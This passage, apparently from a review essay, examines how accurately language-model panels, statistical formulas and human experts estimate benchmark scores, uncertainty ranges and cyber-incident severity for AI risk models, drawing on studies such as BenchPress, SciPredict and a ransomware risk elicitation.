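which falls as x rises. On Cybench, the visible scores average 24.7% when the best agent is hidden and 29.3% when the worst is hidden. Someone who sensibly guesses the average every time therefore gets a correlation of exactly −1. Values of −0.22 and −0.40 are what one would expect from panels that had no idea which agent was missing and guessed somewhere near the middle.

The check rules out that the panels found the answer from patterns in the numbers alone, but it doesn't show whether the names helped because the panels knew the agents' abilities or because they remembered their scores. In two intermediate versions of the experiment, describing the benchmark while hiding the agents' identities barely changed the correlation, but naming the agents while hiding the benchmark restored most of it. This suggests that the panels ranked the agents by general ability and then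 estimated the missing score from the scores of the agents just above and below.

The written reasons describe the same method. One simulated expert estimated GPT-4o's score at about 30% by placing it below Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which scored 38%, and above o3-mini, which scored 22.5%. Lorenz and Fritz present this as an example of informed comparison, but GPT-4o's published score is 12.5%, so the estimate was about 17.5 points too high. Without the model names, the same expert had guessed 32.5%. The names made the reasoning sound better, but here they reduced the error by only about 2.5 points.

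Interpolation is easy when the scores of agents similar to the hidden one are visible. Eight of the 23 CyberGym agents run on the same model as at least one other agent. Averaging the scores of the other agents on that model gives an error of only 2.5 points for these eight. On Cybench, Claude Opus 4 and its successor, Claude Opus 4.1, both scored 38%, so either score predicts the other exactly. An analyst estimating Opus 4's score when it came out could not have used Opus 4.1's, because Opus 4.1 did not exist yet. Lorenz and Fritz hid only one result at a time, so the panels could see scores from later systems that a real forecaster would not have had.

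Risk analysts usually need estimates for the newest and most capable systems, which may well outperform everything tested before. The experiment contains only two such cases, the top-scoring agents on Cybench and CyberGym, so they have little influence on the average error. On CyberGym, the panels' estimates were furthest off when the hidden agent had beaten every agent they could see. The average error of 5 points therefore understates the error to expect for a new top scorer. A better test would hide all results published after a certain date and ask the panel to estimate them from the earlier ones.

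### A formula that fills in missing scores

If the panels mostly interpolate, a statistical formula might do the same job. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, built one called BenchPress. They collected 2,604 public scores for 84 AI models on 133 benchmarks. These scores cover less than a quarter of the possible model-benchmark pairs, because developers publish results for only some benchmarks.

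The formula works on log-odds. A score of s% becomes

L(s) = ln(s/(100 − s))

so that equal steps mean smaller changes near 0 and 100%. For example, the step that takes a model from 50 to 60% takes another model from 90 to about 93%. After putting all the benchmarks on a common scale, BenchPress estimates the score of model m on benchmark b as

overall average + aₘ + c_b + uₘ₁v_b₁ + uₘ₂v_b₂

Here aₘ is how far the model is above or below average, and c_b is the equivalent for the benchmark. The last two terms allow for a model being better at some kinds of test than others. Each model and each benchmark has two numbers for this, which are chosen to fit the known scores as closely as possible, with a penalty for large values. The result is converted back to a percentage. The formula uses no names or descriptions, and no language model.

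To test BenchPress, Zeng and Papailiopoulos repeatedly hid half of each model's scores and estimated them from the rest of the table. The median error was 4.63 points. Lorenz and Fritz's panels had a similar error, but that figure is a mean. BenchPress's mean error is probably larger than its median, because a median ignores the size of the worst misses.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos conclude that two numbers per model are enough, because adding more made the estimates worse. When they analysed groups of models and benchmarks with no missing scores, two factors accounted for more than 90% of the variation. The first is general ability, which raises scores on all 133 benchmarks, and the second separates different kinds of task. The evidence from this analysis is more limited, because few groups were complete, and the one with the most benchmarks had 13 benchmarks and only six models. Still, a dominant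 general-ability factor would explain why the security panels did so well once they knew the agents' names.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the same task. For each hidden score, they showed GPT-5.5 the scores of the five models whose other results were most similar to the target model's.

| Estimator | Median error (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with real names | 3.50 |
| GPT-5.5 with hidden names | 4.70 |
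| BenchPress | 4.63 |

GPT-5.5 did no better than the formula without the names of the models and benchmarks, but its error was about a quarter smaller with them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos attribute this gain to what GPT-5.5 had learned about the models and benchmarks, possibly including memorized scores. Memory accounts for at most about 1.2 points, but the exact amount is unknown because they did not separate results from before and after the training cutoff.

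Hiding the names hurt the estimates far less here than in the security experiment, probably because the five examples still gave GPT-5.5 information about the target: they were models with similar results. Lorenz and Fritz's panels had no such information once the names were hidden. An estimator needs some indication of how capable a system is, which either its name or its scores on other tests can provide.

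### Whether a formula could replace both experts and models

Nobody has run BenchPress on the hidden-score experiment, but the published scores allow a small test of the idea. Six Claude models appear on both Cybench and CyberGym. A straight line through their log-odds is roughly

L(CyberGym) = −0.92 + 0.60 × L(Cybench)

Each estimate in the table comes from a line fitted to the other five models, to keep the test fair. The CyberGym scores are for Anthropic's own agent software.

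| Model | Cybench score (%) | CyberGym score (%) | Estimate from the line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.0 | 14.5 | 14.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35.0 | 22.6 | 21.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 38.0 | 25.0 | 22.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.0 | 28.9 | 34.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.0 | 50.6 | 49.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0 | 66.6 | 63.8 |

The line's average error is about 2.4 points, and even its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the top-scoring agent on CyberGym, is off by less than 3. Six models from one developer are too few to prove much, and the line needs a Cybench score, which the panels estimating CyberGym did not have. But fitting it in a spreadsheet takes a minute, so for a missing score on an established benchmark, a formula like this is worth trying before paying for a panel of experts or models.

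Formulas predict scores less accurately when little is known about the model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress on 27 newly released models, using only the scores of earlier models and a few of the new model's own. The typical median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. The improvement is partly an artefact, because they counted the known scores as predictions with zero error. If a model has 25 scores and ten are known, the median of the 25 errors is the third smallest error among the fifteen scores that had to be predicted.

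BenchPress was also less accurate on benchmarks where scores vary widely, few models have results, or no other benchmark gives similar results. It did worse on weaker models and on those unlike any other in the table. It cannot estimate anything for a benchmark that nobody has used yet, because c_b has to come from existing scores. For the same reason, it cannot estimate an attacker's chance of success. A formula can replace both experts and language models when there is a table to complete, but there is usually no such table when analysts consult experts for an estimate.

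### Predicting scores from descriptions alone

*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task, in which the forecaster sees no table of other scores and so has nothing to interpolate between. The paper adds 1,523 results from 2025 to the 767 already collected. As before, GPT-5 had to estimate the score of an older model, GPT-4 or GPT-4o, from a description of the benchmark.

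GPT-5's mean error was 14.7 points on the older results and 14.8 on those from 2025, which appeared after its training data ended. Always predicting the average score would have given errors of 21.4 and 23.0 points. If GPT-5 had relied heavily on remembered scores, its error should have been larger on the newer results. Among the 2025 results, its error was 15.1 points on newly created tests and 14.7 on tests from earlier papers.

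Descriptions alone reduced the error by about a third compared with the average. The two commercial models in the hidden-score experiment reduced it by half to three-quarters. The benchmarks and systems differed, so this is only a rough indication of how much the visible scores helped.

Web search can undo the protection of a training cutoff by letting a model find the answers. When Park and colleagues gave GPT-5 its built-in search, about 70% of the papers containing the answers became identifiable. They replaced it with their own search tool, which excluded those papers, and the error on the older results fell slightly, from 14.7 to 14.0 points. GPT-5 also estimated 79 results from newly released papers before search engines had indexed those papers. Its error with search was 14.1 points, compared with 25.5 for the average.

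The descriptions may contain hints here too, because the language model that wrote them was shown the actual score so that it would describe the right experiment. Park and colleagues checked 60 descriptions by hand and found none that revealed the score, but a description can suggest that a test is difficult without giving a number. The fresh results went through the same process, so their descriptions may contain hints too.

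In one experiment, researchers rewrote 50 test descriptions so that each question had 2, 4, 5, 10 or 20 possible answers. In all 50 cases, GPT-5's estimates tended to fall as the number of possible answers rose, by an average of 15.6 points. This shows that GPT-5 took the test's design into account, but not that real scores would have fallen by the same amount.

Park and colleagues attributed 34 of GPT-5's 100 largest errors to estimates that stayed too close to the score from random guessing, and 32 to a failure to allow for mistakes that accumulate over several dependent steps. The second kind of error is a concern for risk analysts because an attack is also a series of dependent steps. Risk models split an attack into stages, and asking about each stage separately may reduce the problem.

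### Experiments that nobody had run before

Bansal and colleagues produced new answers instead of using published ones. They took eight machine-learning tasks from Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, and started with a mediocre solution to each. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 proposed and made 288 changes to these solutions, and the researchers measured the effect on the score. In half of the cases, they asked for changes that would make the solution worse, so that a forecaster could not do well by always predicting an improvement. After excluding failed runs and unusable answers, they had 269 outcomes.

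Five models then predicted the score after each change. They received the task, the existing code and its score, the proposed change, and the code that implemented it. The tasks use different measures of success, so Bansal and colleagues divided each change in score by the standard deviation of the score changes on that task. In the table, R² is the squared correlation between predicted and actual changes in score.

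| Model | R² | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% |

An R² of 0.49 corresponds to a correlation of 0.70, well below the 0.91 to 0.98 in the hidden-score experiment, even though Claude Opus 5.5 is much newer than any model in that experiment. The comparison is loose, because the effect of a change to a program may be harder to predict than an agent's overall score. But here no model could have memorized the outcome or interpolated it from neighboring results.

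Background knowledge may still have helped the models, because the competitions are over and they may have read public discussions of which techniques worked. In a competition about requests for free pizza, Opus 5.5 predicted that adding a column showing whether the giver's username was known would improve the score by 2.96 standard deviations. The actual improvement was 2.75. Opus 5.5's accuracy could come from insight into the data or familiarity with the competition. It also predicted that a change to a dog-breed classifier would lower the score by 1.29 standard deviations, but the change raised the score by 1.00.

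Accuracy also varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 for recognizing toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.81 to 0.02. A good result on one task would therefore have been a poor guide to results on another, even within machine learning.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When the actual improvement was 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. Any imperfect forecaster will show this pattern, however, because the most extreme outcomes partly result from things nobody could have foreseen. An analyst who has a prediction and wants to know what outcome to expect needs the slope of actual improvement on predicted improvement. This is R² divided by the reported slope, or 0.49/0.61, so for every extra standard deviation of improvement that Opus 5.5 predicted, the actual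 improvement was larger by only about 0.8. By this measure, its predictions were slightly too bold. For the other four models, the figure is between about 0.6 and 0.7.

The study is also relevant to the objection that models cannot judge systems like themselves. Three of the five forecasters had written some of the proposals, and they were no more optimistic about their own than the other models were. The average difference was 0.01 standard deviations (95% interval −0.06 to 0.08). This is somewhat reassuring, but rating one's own programming idea is different from estimating how dangerous one's own successors will be.

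No people made predictions in this study, so it doesn't compare models with experts. Bansal and colleagues also ran each change only once, so part of every measured effect may be random variation in training, which even a perfect forecaster could not predict. It is therefore unclear how much better anyone could have done.

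## Whether experts and models know how wrong they may be

A 15-point error in an estimate does less damage if the analyst expected that it might be that far off. Risk analysts therefore ask for a range as well as a best guess. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes a study of the damage that invasive species arriving on ships do to the Great Lakes. The experts' combined best guess for sport fishing was a loss of $106 million a year, with a 5% chance that the loss exceeded $800 million. A government deciding how much to spend to keep such species out would want both figures.

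Ranges also matter because uncertainty grows when a risk model multiplies several estimates. In the earlier example, an attack with three stages and a 25% chance at each succeeds about 1.6% of the time. If each estimate could be 5 percentage points too high or too low, the result could be anywhere from 0.8% to 2.7%. With errors of up to 10 points, it could be anywhere from 0.3% to 4.3%.

Two estimators can make identical errors and still differ in usefulness. Suppose both give the same estimates for a hundred quantities, and half the estimates are off by 2 points and half by 18, for a mean absolute error of 10 points. The first estimator gives a range of 10 points on either side of every estimate. These ranges are wider than necessary for fifty quantities and miss the truth for the other fifty, and an analyst can't tell from them which estimates are accurate. The second estimator gives 3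 points on either side for the accurate half and 20 for the rest, so the analyst can use the accurate half as it stands and spend the research budget on the others.

To assess their own uncertainty well, experts and models must be able to tell predictable quantities from unpredictable ones and to judge how far off an estimate may be. They can have one skill without the other.

### Telling which outcomes are predictable

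*SciPredict* tests whether experts and models know which of their predictions to trust. It contains 405 questions about real experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Specialists took them from papers published after March 31, 2025, to keep the results out of the models' training data, and the models could not search the web. Each question describes an experiment and what the scientists measured, and the forecaster predicts the result. One question is about how white-faced capuchin monkeys compare with brown capuchins in tolerating one another and solving puzzles for food. The white-faced monkeys did worse at both. Another is about how far the output of a light modulator drifted in 16 minutes, and any answer from 7.2 to 8.8 decibels counts as correct. About 40% of the questions are multiple-choice, 32% require an answer in words and 28% a number.

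A separate group of specialists, three-quarters of them with doctorates, answered the same questions. The researchers matched specialists to questions by field, but sometimes loosely. For example, the specialities listed for questions on quantum and atomic physics include zoology. Better-matched specialists might have done better.

The experts answered about 20% of the questions correctly, and the 15 models 14 to 26%. These scores are low, since guessing on just the multiple-choice questions would give 10 to 13% overall. The most accurate model without extra background material, Gemini 3 Pro, got 25.3%. Its 5-point lead over the experts could be due to chance, especially since it was the best of 15 models.

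The experts and models also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated 1 and about 80% of the time on those they rated 5. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever feasibility rating they gave, and their confidence ratings were no more informative.

The 80% figure probably comes from a small part of the test. The experts got only 82 of the 405 questions right, so at most about a hundred can have received the top rating. One published example asked for a ratio measured in collisions between gold nuclei. The expert remembered that an earlier run of the same experiment had found about 0.4, gave that as the answer, and rated the question very feasible. The accepted range was 0.25 to 0.40. Some of the experts' skill at recognizing predictable outcomes may therefore come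 from knowing when someone has already measured something similar.

The table gives the average ratings of the experts and four of the models.

| Forecaster | Correct | Average confidence (1–5) | Average feasibility (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20.3% | 2.98 | 2.85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3% | 4.42 | 3.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.1% | 3.32 | 2.95 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.6% | 3.58 | 3.62 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 16.6% | 4.73 | 4.59 |

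Qwen was the most confident of the five and the least accurate. This fits Selby and colleagues' earlier finding that confidence depends more on the model than on the question. The experts were less confident where they were less accurate. They got 9% right in chemistry, with an average confidence of 2.59, and 23% right in biology, with an average confidence of 3.13. Gemini 3 Pro was about equally confident in both subjects, but it was also about equally accurate.

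Giving the models background facts chosen by specialists raised their accuracy by about 3 points on average and left their confidence roughly unchanged. When the models wrote their own background notes first, most became less accurate. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 19.8% to 15.0%, while its average confidence rose slightly, from 4.38 to 4.46.

These results suggest that a model's own ratings cannot be used to decide which questions to give it and which to send to experts. If an analyst kept only the questions that a model rated 5, about four in five of its answers would still be wrong. Experts could sort the questions instead, since the models were more accurate on questions that the experts considered predictable. But the experts rated the questions after working on them, and they were already right about 80% of the time on those they rated 5. Having them sort questions for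 a model would save work only if they could do it quickly, or if their ratings of a few questions applied to many similar ones.

Newer models may judge their own predictions better. Some older models could already give sensible probabilities on other kinds of question. On ForecastBench, GPT-4.5 came fairly close to superforecasters on the Brier score, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, although it could copy the crowd's forecast on some questions.

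### Ranges that leave out the true score

*SciPredict* asked for single answers, so its results don't show whether forecasters' ranges are too narrow. The hidden-score experiment collected ranges from simulated experts, and Lorenz and Fritz report that these contained the true score in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

They warn that the ranges are not calibrated confidence intervals, so treating them like the 90% ranges common in expert elicitation would be misleading. Missing two of ten true values corresponds to 80% coverage, and missing six is close to 39% coverage. An expert whose 90% ranges are accurate has about a 26% chance of missing at least two of ten and about a 0.015% chance of missing at least six.

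The analyst could widen the ranges, but no single correction would suit all three benchmarks, although they are all in computer security. Suppose the errors are normally distributed and all the ranges on a benchmark are too narrow by the same factor. To contain the truth 90% of the time, ranges that now contain it 80% of the time would have to be 1.3 times as wide, and ranges that contain it 39% of the time would have to be 3.2 times as wide. A correction based on known answers could therefore leave the range for a new quantity much too narrow or needlessly wide, even within the same field.

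This problem is easy to overlook because the panels' estimates look well calibrated when measured by expected calibration error, which does not account for the stated ranges. That error was between 1.6 and 4.1 points for the two commercial models.

### Why agreement within a panel misleads

Analysts may also judge uncertainty by how much the panelists disagree. This works if the panelists make separate mistakes, but fails if they share them. For unbiased estimates with a typical error σ and a correlation of ρ between each pair of errors, the typical spread, measured by the standard deviation, is about

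σ √(1 − ρ)

As the correlation rises, this spread shrinks while the error of the panel's average grows. For five estimates with a typical error of 8 points, the figures are:

| Correlation of errors | Spread within the panel | Error of the panel's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 5.7 | 6.2 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 7.7 |

The panel in the last row looks the most certain and is the least accurate.

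In the ransomware study, feedback removed about four-fifths of the disagreement between personas on the same model but hardly any of the disagreement between models. An analyst who used only one model would see its five personas agree to within about half a point, with no sign that another developer's model would have given a noticeably different answer.

Convergence also does not show that the panelists have corrected their mistakes. In one panel, only one member had read the ransom question as intended, and feedback led that member to abandon that reading.

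Writing more varied personas is unlikely to help much. For the malware question, Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five security specialist personas with five identical superforecasters. This changed the panel's estimates by an average of 3.0 points on GPT-5.1 and 1.9 on Claude Opus 4.1, far less than the 16.6-point gap between the two groups of human experts.

The panelists' written reasons are also a poor guide to their uncertainty. Lorenz and Fritz had a language model label the reasons given in the ransomware study and compared the labels with how much each panel's numbers varied. The table uses their measure of spread, where a lower figure means closer agreement.

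| Panel | Reasons that expressed real uncertainty | Spread before feedback | Spread after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 66% | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.1 | 95% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 31% | 0.49 | 0.19 |

GPT-5.1's simulated experts expressed doubt in nearly every answer but gave almost the same numbers as one another. Opus's simulated experts expressed doubt much less often and disagreed more. After feedback, the human experts and the Opus panel both moved closer together, but the humans kept about three-quarters of their original spread, while the Opus panel kept about two-fifths.

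*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee et al., 2024) had already found that when language models imitate survey respondents, their average answers match people's but their answers vary too little. In the newer ransomware study, the models' answers also varied less than people's, even though the task was expert estimation rather than a survey and the personas had different professional backgrounds.

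Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the spread within a panel shows where uncertainty is greatest but not how great it is. They recommend using the first-round spread and the disagreement between different base models instead of the final spread. This is sensible, but models from different developers can share mistakes too. In the ice-sheet study, GPT-5.1 and Opus both gave a median of about 65 millimetres for the ice sheets' contribution to sea level by 2050 under strong warming, while the human experts' median was 120 millimetres. The models may be right, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are.

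### How often human experts are overconfident

Human experts' stated ranges have a poor record too. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015 in which experts gave 90% ranges for questions with known answers in their own fields. Most studies had ten such questions. Of the 320 experts, 87 (27%) had a calibration score above 0.05, a common threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. If all of them had been well calibrated, about 95% would have scored above it. More than half scored below 0.005, and about a third below 0.0001.

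The other 73% were not necessarily all overconfident. An expert could fail by giving ranges that missed too many true values, by consistently guessing too low or too high, or both. Ranges that were merely too wide cannot explain the failures, because no expert answered more than 17 questions, and an expert whose ranges contained all 17 true values, split evenly around the medians, would still score about 0.3.

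Some of the experts who passed were probably overconfident too. With ten questions, an expert whose 90% ranges miss four true values, two on each side, still passes with a score of 0.10. But the test also assumes that the questions are independent, and Calleo's simulations showed that it can reject many well-calibrated experts when the questions are dependent. This may explain some of the failures, though it is less convincing for scores below 0.0001.

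In the Great Lakes study, nine experts answered 13 questions with known answers, and their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 to a few billionths. The expert who gave the narrowest ranges for the quantities of interest had the lowest calibration score, and the expert who gave the widest had the highest. Precision was therefore a poor guide to whom to trust, and asking the experts may not help either. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' rankings of one another reflected experience and publications but not performance.

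Questions with known answers help identify the better-calibrated experts. In 26 of the 33 studies, weighting experts by their performance on some of these questions produced a better combined estimate on the rest than weighting them equally. This suggests that an expert who gives realistic ranges on one set of questions tends to do so on another set from the same field.

A panel can also give good ranges when most of its members do not. Across the 33 studies, the lowest calibration score for an equally weighted panel was 0.04, far better than the scores of many individual experts. The panels did well because the analysts averaged the experts' probability distributions, not the end points of their ranges. Suppose one expert gives a 90% range of 10 to 20 and another gives 40 to 50. Averaging the distributions produces a range of roughly 10 to 50, which reflects the disagreement. Averaging the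 end points produces 25 to 35, which is entirely outside both experts' ranges. When Colson and Cooke averaged the end points, the panel's score fell below 0.05 in 18 of the 33 studies.

The wider ranges are less informative. In the Great Lakes study, the equally weighted panel's ranges were on average 34% wider than the performance-weighted panel's, although the medians were similar.

Averaging distributions would widen the range much less for five personas on one model. If all five give a range of about 30 to 40, the combined range is also about 30 to 40, even if the true answer is far outside it. An analyst could get a wider range by including models from several developers, or human experts who disagree with them. No human experts took part in the hidden-score experiment, so whether they would have given better ranges than the models is unknown.

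## Estimating how severe failures are

Benchmark scores and probabilities cannot exceed 100%, which limits how far off an estimate can be. A risk model also needs the severity of a failure, meaning how much harm it does once it has happened, and that harm has no upper limit. One ransomware victim may lose $20,000 and another $20 million.

### Measuring errors in losses

Mean absolute error can be misleading when losses differ this much. Suppose two estimators assess the same four incidents.

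| True loss | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| $100,000 | $1 million | $100,000 |
| $500,000 | $5 million | $500,000 |
| $20 million | $16 million | $10 million |

A's mean absolute error is $2.4 million and B's is $2.5 million, so A looks slightly better despite being ten times too high on three of the four incidents. The largest loss accounts for all of B's error. A fairer measure uses the ratio of each estimate eᵢ to the true loss tᵢ:

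F = exp[(1/n) Σ |ln(eᵢ/tᵢ)|]

F, the factor by which the estimates are typically too high or too low, is 5.9 for A and 1.2 for B. Ratios also suit risk models because these models multiply severity by other quantities, so doubling the severity doubles the total risk.

However, an insurer who has to pay for all four incidents would prefer A. The losses total $20.6 million, and A's estimates total $22.2 million, while B's total only $10.6 million. The analyst has to decide whether the estimates are for judging single incidents or predicting a total.

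This choice matters because a few large losses often dominate the total. Suppose the median loss is $100,000 and the logarithms of the losses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ. The average loss is then

median × exp(σ²/2)

With σ equal to 2, the average loss is $739,000, more than seven times the median. About 84% of incidents cost less than the average, and the most expensive 1% account for 37% of all losses. A question about the "typical" loss therefore has two defensible answers, the median and the average. The average is also hard to estimate from records, because even with 100 recorded incidents its standard error would be about 73% of the true value.

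Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the ransomware study that Lorenz and Fritz repeated. They warn that the damage per attack probably has a "fat-tailed" distribution, in which rare catastrophes contribute much of the expected harm. They suggest modelling those catastrophes separately, because people find it hard to allow for them when estimating an average. They also note that victims do not always disclose attacks and that ransom payments can change greatly from year to year.

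### When the known answer is a judgment

A recorded loss is a measurement of severity, even if an incomplete one, but much of the available data consists of ratings. In failure mode and effects analysis, for example, engineers list the ways a part can fail and rate the severity of each, commonly from 1 to 10. If a model gives the same rating as the engineers, it has reproduced their judgment, but this agreement doesn't show whether the rating matched the actual damage.

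In a small study, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Preliminary Security Risk Analysis*, Esposito and Palagiano (2024) found that a language model beat six of seven experts at recognizing security risks. They took 141 excerpts from more than 50 past risk analyses at an Italian security company, using 100 to train and validate a version of GPT-3.5 and about 40 to test it against the experts. The possible answers for each excerpt were that it contained a security risk, that it did not, or that more information was needed. The study did not measure how well the model or the experts judged the severity of a risk.

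The trained model was right on 90% of the 40 excerpts and took 18 seconds. The experts took 7 to 15 minutes, and their accuracy ranged from 60 to 100%. The expert with a perfect score was a director of security with 45 years' experience. Three others scored 80%, so the model beat them by four excerpts, which could easily be due to chance. Some reported figures also conflict. One expert's accuracy of 60% implies 16 errors, but the paper reports nine.

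The correct answers came from the company's own finished analyses. The researchers and the company's risk team reviewed every excerpt and agreed unanimously on its label, but no later breach or loss confirmed the labels. Unlike the experts, who received only the three possible answers, the model had learned from 70 labelled examples how the company distinguished "no risk" from "more information needed". Without that training, GPT-3.5 scored 52.5%, lower than every expert. The result is good evidence that a model can quickly learn a company's way of classifying risks, but much weaker evidence that it judges risks better than specialists.

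### Severity scores for software flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) comes closer to measuring severity. An assessor rates a software flaw on eight metrics, such as whether an attacker needs a password and how much confidential data the flaw exposes. A fixed formula converts these ratings into a score from 0 to 10, and each score falls into a band from None to Critical. The scores are not amounts of harm, so a flaw that scores 8 is not twice as damaging as one that scores 4, and it makes no sense to express errors as ratios. Researchers usually report how often a model chooses the right band, but this can penalize a small error and miss a larger one. An estimate of 6.9 for a true score of 7.0 counts as wrong because it falls in Medium instead of High, while an estimate of 4.0 for a true score of 6.9 counts as right because both fall in Medium.

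*Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models on 240 reports from outside researchers who had found flaws in companies' software. The reference answer was the severity score the company and the researcher agreed on. The best model without special training chose the right severity band for 49.6% of the reports, while always answering Medium would have been right for 39.2%. A small model trained on earlier reports reached 56.3%, but Feng and colleagues call this an optimistic upper bound because they used the test reports to choose the training settings. The models tested, which include GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are now old.

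Most of the errors were overestimates. Every untrained model overestimated severity in at least 45% of the reports, whichever instructions it received. When the instructions included an example, no model rated more than one of the 25 Low flaws as Low. The reports are a likely cause, since the people who write them usually earn more for severe flaws and describe what an attacker could do in the worst case. One report showed that a user could change an email address without entering a password. A model inferred that an attacker could take over the account, which was not in the report, and scored the flaw 6.1. When the researchers rewrote the report to separate claims from observed effects, the same model scored the flaw 4.2.

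The reference answers are uncertain too. Feng and colleagues closely examined four reports and compared the agreed score for each with a second published score. The two scores differed for three of the reports. *Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* (Esposito, 2025) also reports a "scarce relationship" among vulnerability severity scores. If two official scores often differ, even a perfect judge of severity could not match both.

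Models do better on the short descriptions in public vulnerability databases, particularly after training on past scores. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) gives these results for a sample of 2,000 flaws:

| Method | Correct severity band |
|---|---|
| Language model without training on past scores | 43.5% at best |
| Statistical method based on word frequencies | 65.3% |
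| Small language model trained on past scores | 69.6% |

The word-frequency method has no understanding of security, yet it came within about 4 points of the trained model. Much of the task seems to be learning which words assessors associate with which scores. The gain from training is similar to the one in the Italian study and probably has the same cause.

Larger models not trained for this task may do better on the separate metrics. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) tested several on more than 31,000 flaws, and Feng and colleagues put GPT-5's average accuracy in that test at about 79% per metric. But one wrong metric can change the severity band, and if the errors were independent, GPT-5 would get all eight metrics right for only about 15% of flaws.

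*VLAI* (2025) describes a small trained classifier that rated the severity of new flaws before they had official scores. About 85% of its ratings matched the severity band that analysts later assigned, and most of the rest were off by one band. The classifier could not have memorized the analysts' ratings, but it was still forecasting their opinion.

None of these tests compared the models with analysts scoring the same flaws from the same text. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (Ullah, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies and found that reported accuracy was highest where there were the fewest possible answers. It concludes that current systems should support analysts rather than replace them.

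### Different ratings without a correct answer

Some studies compare models' ratings with experts' when there is no reference answer. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) asked 50 security and technology professionals and five models to assess a fictitious business partner. Each of the 18 items covered one of the CIS Controls, a widely used list of security practices, and gave the partner's description of its own practices. The participants rated the risk from 0 (low) to 10 (high).

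| Group | Average rating |
|---|---|
| All 50 professionals | 3.60 |
| Senior professionals and specialists | 3.87 |
| Less senior professionals | 3.12 |
| Five models | 1.94 |
| ChatGPT 5, the highest-rating model | 2.92 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, the lowest-rating model | 1.50 |

The models gave lower risk ratings than the professionals, but this does not establish that the models systematically underestimate risk, as Pinto and colleagues conclude. The partner is fictional, so nobody can find out whether it would have suffered a breach, and the professionals may have overestimated the risk. The senior professionals gave the highest ratings, but their seniority does not show that those ratings were accurate, since the most specialized forecasters in the wet-lab survey were the least accurate.

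People and models may also have used the scale differently. Nobody defined what a 3 meant, so two raters with the same level of concern could have given a 2 and a 4. The models' average ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with the professionals', and adding 1.66 points to each model average leaves an average difference of only about 0.4 points per item. Most of the gap is therefore a constant shift, which could come from a different use of the scale or a different view of the risk.

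The professionals also disagreed with one another. Their ratings had a standard deviation of 2.44 points, which is larger than the gap between the two groups' averages, so many professionals probably gave ratings as low as the models'. ChatGPT's ratings did not differ statistically significantly from those of the less senior professionals.

The gap would still matter in practice. If a company investigated every partner rated above 3, it would investigate fewer partners after switching from human raters to models. It could lower its threshold to correct for that, but it would need breach records from real partners to choose the right threshold. A question such as "What is the chance that this partner causes us a loss of more than $100,000 in the next year?" would at least mean the same thing to everyone.

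### The ransomware study

Murray, Quarks and colleagues asked for estimates in meaningful units. Their risk model covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies by criminal groups in the middle of a five-level capability scale. It multiplies the number of such groups, the number of attacks each attempts per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage a successful attack does.

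Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached took part. Each estimated ten quantities for five levels of AI ability, giving a best guess, a range, a confidence level and reasons for all 50 answers. After an online workshop run by superforecasters, the experts submitted a second round of estimates. The simulated panel was five personas run on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It answered only once because a second round had made little difference in earlier trials.

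The simulated panel's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were often lower than the human estimates, by up to 70%. Probabilities leave less room for disagreement, since a 25% chance can at most quadruple but the number of attackers has no upper limit.

These differences multiply, so if two quantities are each 70% lower and everything else is equal, the total risk is 91% lower. The human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated panel's, in some cases more than ten times as large. Extreme answers also pulled the human average above the middle half of the distribution. Murray, Quarks and colleagues think the simulated panel may have underestimated the risk, but a few human experts may equally have overestimated it.

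Even without a true value, an analyst can check whether estimates are consistent. The hypothetical AI system at each level could do everything the systems below it could, so it should help an attacker at least as much. The human panel's estimate of total risk rose steadily with the system's ability, but the simulated panel's estimate sometimes fell. The comparison is not quite fair, because the human experts saw all the levels together, which may have prompted them to give rising answers. The human experts also made mistakes; one gave a figure that was a third of the starting value, apparently without noticing.

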